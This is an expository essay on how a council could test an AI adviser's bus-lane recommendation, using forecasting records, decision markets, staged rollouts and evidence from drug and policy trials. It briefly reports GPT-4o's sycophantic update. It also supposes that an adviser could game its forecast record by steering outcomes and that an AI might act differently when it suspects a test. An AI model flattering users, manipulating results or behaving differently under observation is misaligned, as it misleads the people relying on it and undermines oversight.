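If the simulator shares the planner's assumption, it will confirm that assumption every time, and the chance that the assumption is wrong stays at 20%. The council would be more confident for no reason. Playing out a Go position with KataGo on both sides has the same weakness when both copies miss the same capture.

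Suppose the adviser overestimates how readily drivers switch because the plans it learned from mostly succeeded. If the same model then plays the commuters, they will probably switch too readily. A model from another company might help less than expected, because it may have learned from the same plans.

The council would get a more independent check by taking the number of switchers from a local survey or a past event on its roads. Suppose roadworks closed one lane for a month last spring, and the bus company counted its passengers before and during the closure. The engineers could give the simulator only the earlier count and use it to predict the later one. If it predicted three times as many new passengers as the buses carried, the council would have reason to doubt the simulated commuters. It would also have reason to doubt the adviser's claim about drivers if the same model had produced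 both.

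## Can forecasts replace the known outcome?

Even without a model of its road, the council could ask a forecaster how likely the average journey is to fall to 25 minutes within a year of the lanes opening. Nobody can check that forecast before the vote, but the forecaster may have answered hundreds of other questions whose outcomes are now known. A good record on those questions is a reason to trust the new forecast, just as a chess engine's record is a reason to play a move that nobody understands.

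### Scoring a probability

The usual measure of such a record is the Brier score. It counts an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, and averages the squared gap between the forecasts and the outcomes. For *N* forecasts *p* with outcomes *o*,

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that the bus company will raise its fares this year. If it does, she scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it doesn't, she scores 0.8² = 0.64. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 on each.

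Because the error is squared, an honest forecast gets the lowest expected score, which is the best one. If an event's true probability is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, her expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). She can't change the second term, and the first is zero only if she says *q*. For an event with a 70% chance, saying 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while saying 100% gives 0.30.

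A useful record can be built from about 29 independent questions. A forecaster who always says 80% or 20%, and whose events happen at those rates, has an average Brier score of 0.16, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. After about 29 questions, that gap equals two standard errors. Bus corridors are too rare to provide that many questions, so most of the record has to come from other subjects. The council must then judge whether skill at predicting elections and interest rates carries over to predicting what commuters will do.

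Explanations are a poor substitute for such a record. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected experts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, and began collecting predictions that events could prove wrong. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the experts did barely better than chance. Tetlock later identified a small group of people who did much better and called them superforecasters.

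The record supports only the forecaster's numbers, though. Her Brier score would be the same if every reason she wrote beside them were wrong.

### How good are AI forecasters?

The best-known comparison between AI systems and superforecasters is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes its two kinds of question. Every two weeks, software generates 250 questions from data series such as share prices and counts of riots. Another 250 come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. In October 2025, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best language model had 0.101, both adjusted for question difficulty.

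By July 2026 that gap had probably closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The benchmark now converts the Brier score to an index, 100 × (1 − √BS), on which a perfect forecaster gets 100 and one who always says 50% gets 50. In October, according to Harford, the superforecasters scored 68.9, the best AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. Even the top score is closer to 50 than to 100, and equals what a forecaster would get by giving a 68.9% chance to each of a list of events that all happened.

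The people and the machines answered different questions. The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024. The institute links the two sets with a statistical adjustment that it admits is becoming less reliable. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, and in mid-October Harford said it was still gathering human forecasts.

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to the comparison between AI systems and superforecasters because the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, although research has found that they do better in teams. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 results complained that the benchmark instead favors the humans, because it compares one AI system with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than its individual members.

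A newer contest on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem of old forecasts by having teams of professionals and AI programs answer the same questions at the same time. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat the ten best programs by an average of 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out luck (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual program, but the two sides now seem to be about equal on questions like these.

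Good Judgment also doubts that the benchmark's questions are the ones decision-makers need answered. One asked whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. The company also complains that models may copy the market prices they are given. Bastani and colleagues had found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its instructions.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) measured how much forecasters add to those prices. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price on the day the forecasts were due, and none clearly did better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. The superforecasters had also seen a market price, so the complaint about copying applies to people as well as machines. Comparing the entries with the market price slightly favors the market, because the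 price in the instructions was ten days older than the one used for scoring.

This matters to the council because no prediction market covers its road. Without the market price, the benchmark's own test models scored 51.5 on market questions, barely above the 50 that anyone can get by always answering 50%. With the price they scored 68.1, but simply copying it would have scored 70.9. Those models had only basic instructions and no access to news, so an AI that can search the web should do better than 51.5.

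Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, built a forecasting program that searches for evidence and keeps a running summary of it. On 400 past questions, the program beat a simple rule by 3.4 index points. The rule used market prices where they existed and historical frequencies elsewhere. Most of the gain came from questions about data series. On market questions the gain was 2.3 points, which could be due to chance.

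### When adopting the plan is itself a clue

A forecaster with an excellent record can still mislead the council if the council asks the obvious question, "How likely are shorter journeys if we open the lanes?" The answer is a conditional forecast, the probability of an outcome given a particular action. It doesn't necessarily tell the council what the action would change.

Suppose a plan does nothing at all, and its success depends entirely on the economy.

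| Economy | Probability | Chance that the plan is adopted | Success with the plan | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50% | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Weak | 50% | 20% | 30% | 30% |

A forecaster who knows only that a city adopted the plan should put an 80% chance on a strong economy, so her forecast of success is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%. If the city didn't adopt the plan, the chance of a strong economy is 20%, and her forecast is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 30% = 38%. Both forecasts are right given what she knows, and nobody with only that information could expect a better Brier score. But the plan doesn't change the chance of success, so a council would be wrong to read the 24-point gap as the plan's effect.

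To find the treatment effect, the forecaster has to stop the plan from telling her anything about the economy. She can forecast success separately for each state of the economy and weight the results by how likely each state is in general:

$$P(\text{success if the city acts}) = \sum_{e} P(\text{success} \mid \text{plan}, e)\,P(e)$$

This gives 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30% = 50%, and the same calculation without the plan also gives 50%.

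Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that forecasting experts suggest doing this with many more variables. Ten yes-or-no facts have 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person to forecast one by one, but an AI could do it at modest expense. At least one company tries something similar, although Alexander knows of no study of how well it works.

The calculation gives the wrong answer if it omits a fact that affects both the decision and the result, such as a large employer's plans to leave the city centre, or if it includes one that the plan changes. For example, the lanes are supposed to work by attracting new passengers, so a forecaster who compared cities with equal numbers of bus passengers would remove the effect that the adviser predicted.

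If a shop raises its prices in busy weeks, high prices and high sales will appear together in its records. A program can use this pattern to forecast sales accurately and still be badly wrong about what would happen if the owner raised prices in a quiet week. *From Forecasting to World Modeling* (2026) tested forecasting models on this problem. When prices responded to demand, more data improved the forecasts but not the estimates of price's effects. A model trained specifically for causal questions estimated those effects no more accurately than the forecasting models did.

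Alexander writes that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters about a year earlier and found them significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought the current systems were still behind the best superforecasters.

Forecasts of a single decision's effect are hard to score because the alternative never happens. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) avoids this problem by using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which computer players build rival empires. Researchers can save a game, change one thing, such as a country's form of government, and let both versions run. In a small pilot, an Anthropic model called Claude Opus 4.5 made much worse forecasts when told that a country had become a republic. Adding a condition that changed nothing had almost no effect, so the word "if" did not cause the errors. The model dates from 2025, and current ones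 may do better. Unlike a game of *Freeciv*, though, the council's road has no fixed rules and cannot be reset.

### Letting a market choose

The economist Robin Hanson proposed using markets to make decisions as well as predictions. A decision market for the bus lanes would offer two contracts. One pays £1 if the lanes open and the average journey falls to 25 minutes. The other pays £1 if the lanes don't open and the average journey still falls to 25 minutes. Traders get their money back on the contract for the option that isn't chosen. If the first contract costs more than the second, the council builds the lanes.

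In the economy example, well-informed traders would price the contracts at 62p and 38p, and anyone following the market would choose a plan that does nothing. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* argues that no wording of the contracts can fix this, because a contract has to pay out on something people can observe.

Supporters of decision markets can reply that the problem comes from how the council decides. If the council promises to decide on a fixed day, using the prices alone, then adopting the plan reveals nothing about the economy that the traders hadn't already taken into account. This is a good reply if the council keeps its promise and traders share what they know, but councils tend to keep some discretion and use it when they learn something new.

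If the council follows the prices, traders can also lose the incentive to correct them. Suppose the contract for the lanes costs 62p, and a traffic engineer knows that the real chance of success is 30%. She can profit by betting against the lanes only if the council builds them. If her bets push the price below 38p, the council drops the plan and returns her money, so she earns nothing for preventing a mistake.

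Deciding some cases at random solves both problems. The council could announce that it will toss a coin in one case out of ten, and that the contracts will pay out only in those cases. The coin toss is unrelated to the economy, so the price of each contract becomes an estimate of what happens when the city acts or doesn't. The engineer also has a reason to bet, since a coin toss may still commit the city to the lanes after she has persuaded everyone that they are a bad idea.

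The restriction on payouts is essential. If the contracts paid out in every case, a coin toss in one case in ten would shrink the gap in the example only from 62% against 38% to about 61% against 39%.

With the coin, the council must take the option it thinks worse in one case out of 20, and a voter whose street gets that option may not accept good data as a reason for it. The engineer's bet on the lanes counts only if the coin is tossed and picks them, a 5% chance, so the stakes must be 20 times as large to give her the same incentive. No sensible leader would keep a promise to follow the coin on a merger or a war.

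A lottery is easier to defend when a city has many similar decisions to make. If 20 roads look about equally suitable for bus lanes, choosing among them at random does little harm, because nobody knows which would be better. But small decisions attract few traders. Alexander notes that even large prediction markets have been slow to offer conditional contracts, partly because of the refunds and because customers prefer betting on sport.

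AI forecasters don't need customers or winnings. Astral Codex Ten suggests asking them for the causal answer, even though nobody could grade it afterwards. This would be cheap, but the reason to trust a forecaster is its record of graded answers, and ungraded answers can't provide one. Randomised decisions could. Vivalt's test of GPT-6 Astra on the results of randomised trials already provides such a record for research, and a city could build one for bus lanes by choosing by lottery which roads get them.

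Even a perfect decision market would only tell the council whether to build, not whether the adviser's reason is true.

### Turning the reason into predictions

To test the reason, the council has to ask what else would happen if the reason were true. Suppose 6,000 people travel along the road each morning, 1,200 by bus and 4,800 by car, and each trip takes 30 minutes. The council asks for the figures behind the adviser's 25-minute forecast and gets the middle column of this table. The last column shows one way the year could turn out.

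| Each morning | Before | Adviser's prediction for month 12 | Possible result in month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People travelling by bus | 1,200 | 3,000 | 1,200 |
| People travelling by car | 4,800 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Time by bus | 30 minutes | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Time by car | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Average time | 30 minutes | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |

Suppose that, as the adviser predicted, buses reach the forecast speed and 1,800 drivers leave the road, but none of those drivers switch to the bus. They may be working from home or driving through side streets. The plan has then met the council's own target exactly, but the adviser's reason for it is false.

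A council that counted only cars and minutes would have taken this result as confirmation. The number of bus passengers matters most because the adviser's reason and its rivals make different predictions about it. Someone also has to ask new passengers how they used to travel, since they might have walked or taken another bus route.

The predictions also need dates and probabilities. Suppose that before the vote the adviser commits itself to these:

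- In the first full month, buses will average 20 minutes or less (90%).
- By the end of month 3, at least 600 bus passengers each morning will be former drivers (70%).
- By the end of month 12, at least 1,500 will be (60%).

If the first comes true and the other two don't, the scores are 0.01, 0.49 and 0.36. They average 0.29, which is worse than answering 50% each time. Three related predictions are far too few to judge the adviser's skill, but they show where its argument failed. Buses would have become faster, but fewer drivers than predicted would have switched to them. The council would have known by month 3 that something was wrong.

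The missed prediction would be weaker evidence against the adviser's reasons if the bus drivers had been on strike since month 2. The council should therefore write down in advance which events would excuse a missed prediction. If it waits until afterwards, the adviser can probably find an excuse for any result.

Other forecasters can assign their own probabilities to the same list before the council votes. If they agree that buses will be faster but see only a 15% chance that 1,500 drivers will switch to them, the council knows which part of the argument to question. This fits de Neufville's view in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that a single probability is of little use to decision-makers, who also need to know why an outcome is likely and what would make it more or less likely. He works with an AI forecasting company and expects AI to make such detailed questioning affordable.

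Predictions about steps are still conditional forecasts, and meeting all of them doesn't prove the reason is right. If petrol prices doubled in month 2, 1,800 drivers might have moved to the buses without any new lanes. A failed prediction is more informative. If hardly any passengers used to drive, drivers switching to buses can't have shortened the journeys.

### Distant outcomes and rare ones

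The track records that justify trust in forecasters come mostly from questions that resolve quickly. A Metaculus tournament in early 2026 had 297 scored questions, all about events due by May of that year. Records on long-term questions take years to build. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, both superforecasters and specialists, about long-term dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The long-term questions are still open, but *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the near-term ones could be scored by mid-2025 and that the two groups did about equally well on them.

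Astral Codex Ten asked an AI forecaster how likely the rate of colds in the United States was to halve by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources, and it put the chance at 7%. A second AI said 8.8% and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. All three could have made the same mistake, and nobody will know for 14 years. People can check some of the AI's reasons sooner. For example, it predicted that few people would use a nasal spray every day to avoid a mild illness, which a trial could test.

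Forecasts of rare events are hard to check even when the outcome is known quickly. Suppose one forecaster gives the bus company a 1% chance of going bankrupt this year, and another gives it 0.1%. If a bankruptcy would cost the city £100 million, the first forecast implies an expected loss of £1 million and the second £100,000, which may decide whether the city buys insurance. But if the company survives, the forecasters' Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.000001, a difference too small to matter in any average. Even a hundred such companies might not show which forecaster is right, because if the 1% forecast is correct for all of them, there is still a 37% chance that none goes bankrupt.

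Forecasters can look accurate for a long time by assuming things will continue as usual. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) uses *Freeciv* to study this, because a country's finances in the game can grow steadily until a war ruins them. In the earlier pilot in *ForecastBench-Sim*, forecasters were asked for a level that they thought a country's treasury had only a 10% chance of falling below. At the longest horizons, the treasury fell below that level about half the time.

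There is some evidence of a similar weakness outside games. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions, in which events generally happened as often as forecasters predicted. But forecasts were consistently too high or too low in some of the areas with the most serious consequences.

AI progress has been another exception. Alexander writes that in summer 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, that year, and AI solved one. One such miss is weak evidence of bad forecasting, since one in 20 events with a 5% chance should happen, but Alexander says the best forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

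### Forecasts that change the result

A published forecast can affect what it predicts. If the council announces that 1,800 drivers will switch, the bus company may put on more buses, and the better service will attract drivers who would otherwise have stayed in their cars. Suppose 600 drivers would switch with today's timetable, and every two switchers in the forecast lead to one more in reality. If the forecast is *f*, the number who switch is

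$$600 + \tfrac{1}{2}f$$

A forecast of 1,800 produces 1,500 switchers, and a forecast of 600 produces 900. Only a forecast of 1,200 comes true. An adviser optimizing only its Brier score would therefore say 1,200, although the city might get more people onto buses by announcing 1,800. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts, as when a warning of terrible queues persuades enough people to stay at home that the queues never form.

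The council can avoid some of this by keeping a forecast sealed until the result is known. It can't seal the adviser's main prediction, because councillors have to read it before they vote. Harford quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who says that the only way to be sure where people will be tomorrow is to make them be there. An adviser with influence over the timetable could similarly improve its record by making its own predictions come true.

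### Outcomes without an agreed score

None of this works until someone writes a question with a definite answer. Even the question about colds was harder to write than it looks, because halving the number of colds isn't the same as halving the number of people who catch one. The human superforecaster's answer depended on how she read the wording.

"Will the bus lanes make the city better off?" is a much worse question to forecast. The council could instead have forecasters compete to predict average journey times, and the winning forecast might be very accurate, but the shopkeepers never agreed to be judged by journey times.

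Hanson suggests separating the two tasks, so that people vote on what they value and traders bet on how to get it. For the bus lanes, the council could ask for separate forecasts of journey times for bus passengers and drivers, shop closures and accidents, and then argue openly about how many closed shops a faster journey is worth. The forecasts can't settle that argument, but they can stop each side from inventing its own numbers. They also cover only what somebody thought to ask about, so if nobody asks where delivery lorries will stop, forecasters won't lose points for failing to mention it.

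## Can a staged rollout replace the test?

A staged rollout carries out a plan in steps of growing size, with a decision after each to continue, change or stop. If the council starts by opening bus lanes on one road, the drivers are real, so nobody has to assume how many will switch to buses. Delivery lorries will turn up too, and anyone can see where they stop, whereas forecasters can ignore them if nobody asks.

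### One corridor first

Suppose the city is considering lanes on ten main roads, and the adviser gives the same reason for all of them. The council could proceed like this:

1. Write down the predicted effect and the reason for it, using the dated predictions the adviser made before the vote.
2. Open the lanes on one road, and choose similar roads without lanes for comparison.
3. Decide in advance which results would end the trial, and when to look at them.
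4. Measure journey times, count passengers, and ask new passengers how they used to travel.
5. If the results are good enough, open lanes on three roads and then on all ten, measuring again each time.

The comparison roads give a rough idea of what would have happened without the lanes. Suppose the average journey on the trial road falls from 30 minutes to 25, while on the comparison roads it falls from 30 to 28 because petrol has become more expensive. The estimated effect of the lanes is

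$$(25-30)-(28-30) = -3 \text{ minutes}$$

This comparison assumes that, without its lane, the trial road would have changed as much as the others did. The council can't establish that from one road. When it extends the trial, it can draw lots for the order in which the other nine roads get their lanes. The roads still waiting then make a fairer comparison.

The council also has to measure traffic on the side streets, because 1,800 drivers could leave the main road each morning, as the adviser predicted, and all take short cuts through them.

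| Each morning | People | Minutes each, before | Minutes each, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus passengers | 1,200 | 30 | 20 |
| Drivers who stay on the main road | 3,000 | 30 | 27 |
| Drivers who move to side streets | 1,800 | 30 | 27 |
| People already using the side streets | 4,400 | 15 | 21 |

The lanes have saved no time overall, because the 10,400 people in the table spend 246,000 minutes travelling in total both before and after. But a survey of the main road would show that the average journey had fallen to 25 minutes. If diverted cars slow down a comparison road, that will also make the lanes look better than they are.

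The council has to set its stopping rule before it looks at any results, because each extra check raises the chance of seeing a saving that isn't real. Suppose the lanes do nothing, and the council tests for a saving at the 5% level after each of five equal batches of data. The chance of at least one false positive is about 14%. Using a threshold of about 1.6% for each test brings the overall chance back to 5%. The council may want a looser rule for stopping because of harm, since wrongly removing the lanes is a smaller mistake than leaving a dangerous junction open.

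### No accidents so far

Suppose councillors worry that ambulances will get stuck behind cars in the one remaining lane. During the trial, 300 ambulances use the road and none is seriously delayed.

If the chance of a serious delay is *p* on each trip and the trips are independent, the chance of seeing none in 300 trips is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

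$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1\%$$

For *n* trips without a serious delay, the bound is about 3/*n*. If ambulances make 20,000 trips a year along the ten roads, a 1% rate would mean 200 serious delays a year, and the trial can't rule that out. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trips without a serious delay.

The trips also aren't fully independent. If all 300 took place in a mild winter, they are weak evidence about what will happen in snow.

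### What drug trials show about good reasons

Drug companies have more experience of staged testing than almost anyone. Phase I trials test a new drug on a small number of people, mainly for safety. Phase II trials test for signs that it works in patients, and Phase III trials test it on many more patients, usually against a placebo or the existing treatment. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives the share of drugs that passed each stage between 2014 and 2023.

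| Stage | Drugs that passed |
|---|---|
| Phase I | 47% |
| Phase II | 28% |
| Phase III | 55% |
| Regulator's review | 92% |

Multiplying these gives 6.7%, so about one in 15 drugs that enter Phase I reaches the market. The rate varies widely by disease, from 4.5% for respiratory drugs to 19.1% for blood disease drugs, according to the data company Citeline. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that industry-wide success rates had not changed from the year before.

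A low pass rate can mean that a stage is working well. The success rate in Phase I drug trials fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40%, and Norstella attributes part of the fall to better biological measurements, which let companies drop a drug early if it isn't having the intended effect in the body.

Every drug in Phase II comes with a stated reason, such as "this molecule blocks a protein that the tumour needs". Experts have believed it enough to spend millions, and laboratory and animal tests have usually supported it. Lack of effect still caused about 50% to 60% of failures in Phases II and III between 2008 and 2015, according to analyses that Shih (2018) cites. *Phase II and Phase III attrition rates 2011-2012* found 148 failures in those two years. Companies explained 105 of them, citing lack of effect in 56% of these cases and safety in 28%. If none of the 43 unexplained failures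 was due to lack of effect, its share of the total falls to about 40%.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how often a good reason to expect a drug to work proves right in patients. If 72% of drugs fail in Phase II, and half to three fifths of those failures are for lack of effect, then 36% to 43% of all drugs in Phase II don't work well enough, while 28% pass. So among drugs whose trials gave a clear answer, more failed to show the expected benefit than showed it. The estimate mixes figures from different years and two phases, but even if it is far off, a plausible mechanism would still seem a poor guarantee that a drug will work.

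Some of the failures may have happened even though the mechanism was true, because the dose was too low or the trial enrolled the wrong patients.

The figures are very different when every abandoned trial is counted. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* classified 28,561 stopped trials and found that only 7.6% had stopped because of negative results, while 37% had too few participants. This count leaves out trials that ran to the end and found that the drug didn't work. Xtalks' *Clinical Trial Failures of 2026* describes an analysis in which the number of Phase II and III trials that companies ended early roughly doubled from 2013 to 2023, with more of them ending for commercial reasons. The share of failures due to lack of effect may therefore have fallen since 2015.

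Six decades of progress in biology have not made the reasons noticeably more reliable. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, combined 25 earlier publications and found that about 91% of drugs entering trials failed in the 2010s, compared with 90% in the 1960s. They attribute 77% of failures to biology, which includes lack of effect, safety and how the body absorbs a drug. Several of the researchers work for organisations that promote or develop alternatives to animal testing, so they have an interest in showing that animal tests predict badly, but other analyses give similar failure rates.

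AI has improved the early results more than the later ones. Roland reports that drugs developed with AI at small companies passed Phase I 75% of the time over the latest three years, well above comparable drugs, but did no better than them in Phase II. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives a similar account, with success near 90% in Phase I and about the usual 40% in Phase II. (Its sources count success differently from Norstella's.)

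The results of the programmes Roland examined are weak evidence that AI is good at making safe molecules but no better than people at knowing what will cure a disease. In most of these programmes, AI designed a molecule to act on a target that biologists already knew about. People had supplied the main part of the reason for expecting the drug to work, so the Phase II results hardly test AI's judgement of it. The number of drugs was also small.

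Passing Phase II doesn't prove that a drug works either, since 45% of the drugs that pass fail Phase III. Dementia Researcher's *When drug discovery fails* describes cancer drugs that block TIGIT, a protein that restrains immune cells. Phase II results for one combination were clean and encouraging, but researchers halted the Phase III trial when early results showed that patients on the combination lived no longer than those on the usual treatment. A later article attributed the failure to an incomplete understanding of how the drugs work.

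Some of these disappointments occur because a drug passed the earlier trial by chance. Suppose 30% of the drugs entering Phase II work, and 80% of those pass the trial, along with 10% of the rest. Then only 77% of the drugs that pass work. If 90% of the working drugs and 2.5% of the others then pass Phase III, about 99% of the drugs that pass both stages work. Neither trial alone would reach 99%, which is the best argument for testing in stages.

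### Kenya's contract teachers

A policy can change as it expands, unlike a drug, which stays the same in every trial phase. Trials in several countries had found that pupils learned more when schools hired extra teachers on short contracts, seemingly in part because these teachers had to do well to keep their jobs. The Kenyan government announced a national scheme in 2009, and *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) tested it in 192 schools.

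They divided the schools at random into three equal groups. One group got a contract teacher through World Vision Kenya, part of an international charity. Another got a teacher on the same terms through the government, and the third got none. The charity's teachers raised test scores by about 0.18 standard deviations, while the government's had an effect close to zero.

The government hadn't waited for this result. The trial began in June 2010, and in October the government hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country. The teachers' union sued and organised a national strike, and in September 2011 the government agreed to give the contract teachers permanent jobs.

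This agreement didn't cover the teachers in the trial, but almost 40% of those in the government's group thought the union represented them, compared with 15% in the charity's. If they expected permanent jobs too, the short contract no longer gave them much reason to work harder. The government also paid salaries an average of three months late, compared with two months for the charity.

The implementer is the best-supported cause, because the trial randomly assigned who ran the scheme in each school. Scale probably also contributed, through the union's reaction. The gap between the groups was about half as large where the government's trial teachers had no contact with the union or the 18,000 new teachers. But that contact was not random, so other differences between the schools could explain the smaller gap.

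Bold and colleagues had test results only for the government's schools in the trial, not for the 18,000 teachers in the national scheme, so The Economist's *More is less* is wrong to say the evaluation found that the government's reform had no effect. They still have reason to be pessimistic, because the national scheme dropped the training that helped parents and school committees supervise the new teachers. In the trial, this training seemed to matter a lot when combined with higher pay, although few schools had both.

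### Loans for people who were leaving anyway

In northern Bangladesh, work and food run short each year before the main harvest. A programme called No Lean Season lent poor families about $20 so that one member could travel elsewhere for work. VoxDev's *The path to scale* reports that in the early trials, people in families offered the money ate 550 to 700 more calories a day, about as much as an extra meal.

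The charity Evidence Action then expanded the programme. According to GiveWell's *Update on No Lean Season’s top charity status*, it offered loans to 158,155 households in 2017, almost ten times as many as the year before. The 2017 trial found no effect on how many people travelled.

In *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale*, Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues (2023) blame loan officers' incentives. Suppose that out of every 100 households, 35 will send someone away to work with or without a loan, 30 will do so only with a loan, and 35 never will. An officer with 30 loans can raise migration by 30 percentage points if he gives them all to the middle group, but he won't raise it at all if he gives them to households that would have sent someone anyway. Every borrower travels in both cases, so the officer's employer sees the same perfect record.

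The second choice is much easier for an officer whose job depends on how many loans he makes. When the researchers asked households in 2018, only just over half remembered getting an offer, and those most likely to travel anyway remembered more often. The effect that year was at most 12 percentage points, compared with 25 to 40 in the early trials.

The implementer was therefore probably the cause, but the problem grew with scale because officers had more households to cover and less supervision. The lender also used a bad measure, counting loans when it needed to count extra journeys. This explanation is incomplete. The 2018 loans had no effect in districts next to the original ones, even though the families there looked similar. Mitchell and colleagues also describe their paper as preliminary.

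They did rule out one obvious explanation, that thousands of extra migrants had competed for the same jobs. They had left some villages without loans in areas where most other villages had them. Slightly more people from these villages went away to work, whereas competition would have kept people at home.

### An update that users liked

The main problem with OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 was the measure used to judge it. The update made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and told them what they wanted to hear, even when this encouraged anger or rash decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company missed the sycophancy.

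The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests. The company then gave it to a small number of users, whose reactions also looked good compared with those of people using the old version. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the good results and released the update over 24 and 25 April. By 27 April it could see that this was a mistake, and on 28 April it began restoring the old version.

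None of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. The trial with users mostly measured whether they liked the answers, and people often like flattery. A trial ten times as large would probably have produced the same wrong result with a smaller margin of error. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, so the training had the same weakness. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

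The council would repeat this mistake if it judged its trial by asking bus passengers whether they liked the lanes. It should also listen to a bus driver who reports a problem at one junction, even if the averages look fine.

### Plans that don't come in stages

OpenAI could withdraw its update within about a day because the model ran on computers under its control. But a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can't recall the copies. Many other decisions, such as demolishing a neighbourhood or starting a war, can't be undone either, and a small first step may be enough to make them final.

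A step that looks easy to reverse can become permanent after it starts. Kenya hired its 18,000 teachers on two-year contracts that it said it wouldn't renew, but a year later it had promised them permanent jobs. The bus lanes could also become permanent if the company buys 40 new buses for the trial and its drivers' union defends the jobs.

Some harms appear only when everyone takes part. One corridor might need 20 extra bus drivers, whom the company can hire locally. Ten corridors might need 200, and the company may have to raise wages and then fares. The council could look for such harms by opening several roads in one district and a single road in another, much as the researchers in Bangladesh varied how many villages got loans. But no district is large enough to show how bus drivers' wages would change across the whole city.

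Other effects take years. People may move house because the bus is faster, and shops may close only when their leases run out. If the council waited five years after each of three stages, it would need 15 years to finish, and some travellers would be stuck in traffic for most of those years when they could have had a better service. Patients face the same problem. A new drug takes more than 13 years to develop on average, according to Filipova and colleagues.

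Some plans also work only if everyone carries them out at once. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in a single night in 1967, because letting a tenth of drivers switch first would have caused crashes. Bus lanes have a milder version of this problem. Suppose many commuters need two buses, along two different roads, and will leave their cars at home only if both are fast. Ten roads make 45 pairs. Adding lanes to one road completes none of them, and adding lanes to five roads completes ten. A stopping rule based on new passengers could therefore end the plan after the first road, even if lanes on all ten would have been a success.

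An AI system that suspects it is being tested may behave differently than it would in real use, so a small trial may not show how it will act later.

### Small losses

These limits matter less if a stage is meant to avoid a large loss. Suppose the bus-lane plan is equally likely to gain the city £2 million on every road or to lose it £2 million on every road, including the cost of removing the lanes. If the council builds lanes on all ten roads at once, its expected gain is zero, and it has a 50% chance of losing £20 million.

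Now suppose it builds one road first, and the result of this trial is right only 70% of the time. A good result would still leave a 30% chance that the plan is bad, which is a long way from proof. But if the council builds the other nine roads only after a good result, its chance of losing £20 million falls to 15%. The first road has an expected gain of zero, and the other nine add

$$0.5 \times 0.7 \times 18 - 0.5 \times 0.3 \times 18 = £3.6 \text{ million}$$

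The drawback is a 15% chance that the council drops a good plan. If the first road is hard to undo, or likely to look bad even if the full plan is good, a staged rollout can easily be the worse choice.

No Lean Season can be read as a success for this approach. Evidence Action tested the expanded programme as carefully as the early version. Kanika Bahl, who runs the charity, says in Apolitical's *Scaling what to do when the evidence disappoints* that this is how it found out the programme wasn't working. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, halved its estimate of the programme's cost-effectiveness and stopped recommending it. Evidence Action closed the programme after further problems with its local partner. In a model by Naguib, one of the researchers on the Bangladesh study, funders who relied on a single early study did much worse over time than those who planned when to test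 again.

The losses from a small trial can be trivial, as when the AI shopkeeper in Anthropic's Project Vend sold metal cubes below cost, but they stay small only if someone is willing to stop the trial. The council could make stopping easier by marking the first lanes with paint and plastic posts, and by waiting for a year of results before ordering the concrete kerbs or the new buses.
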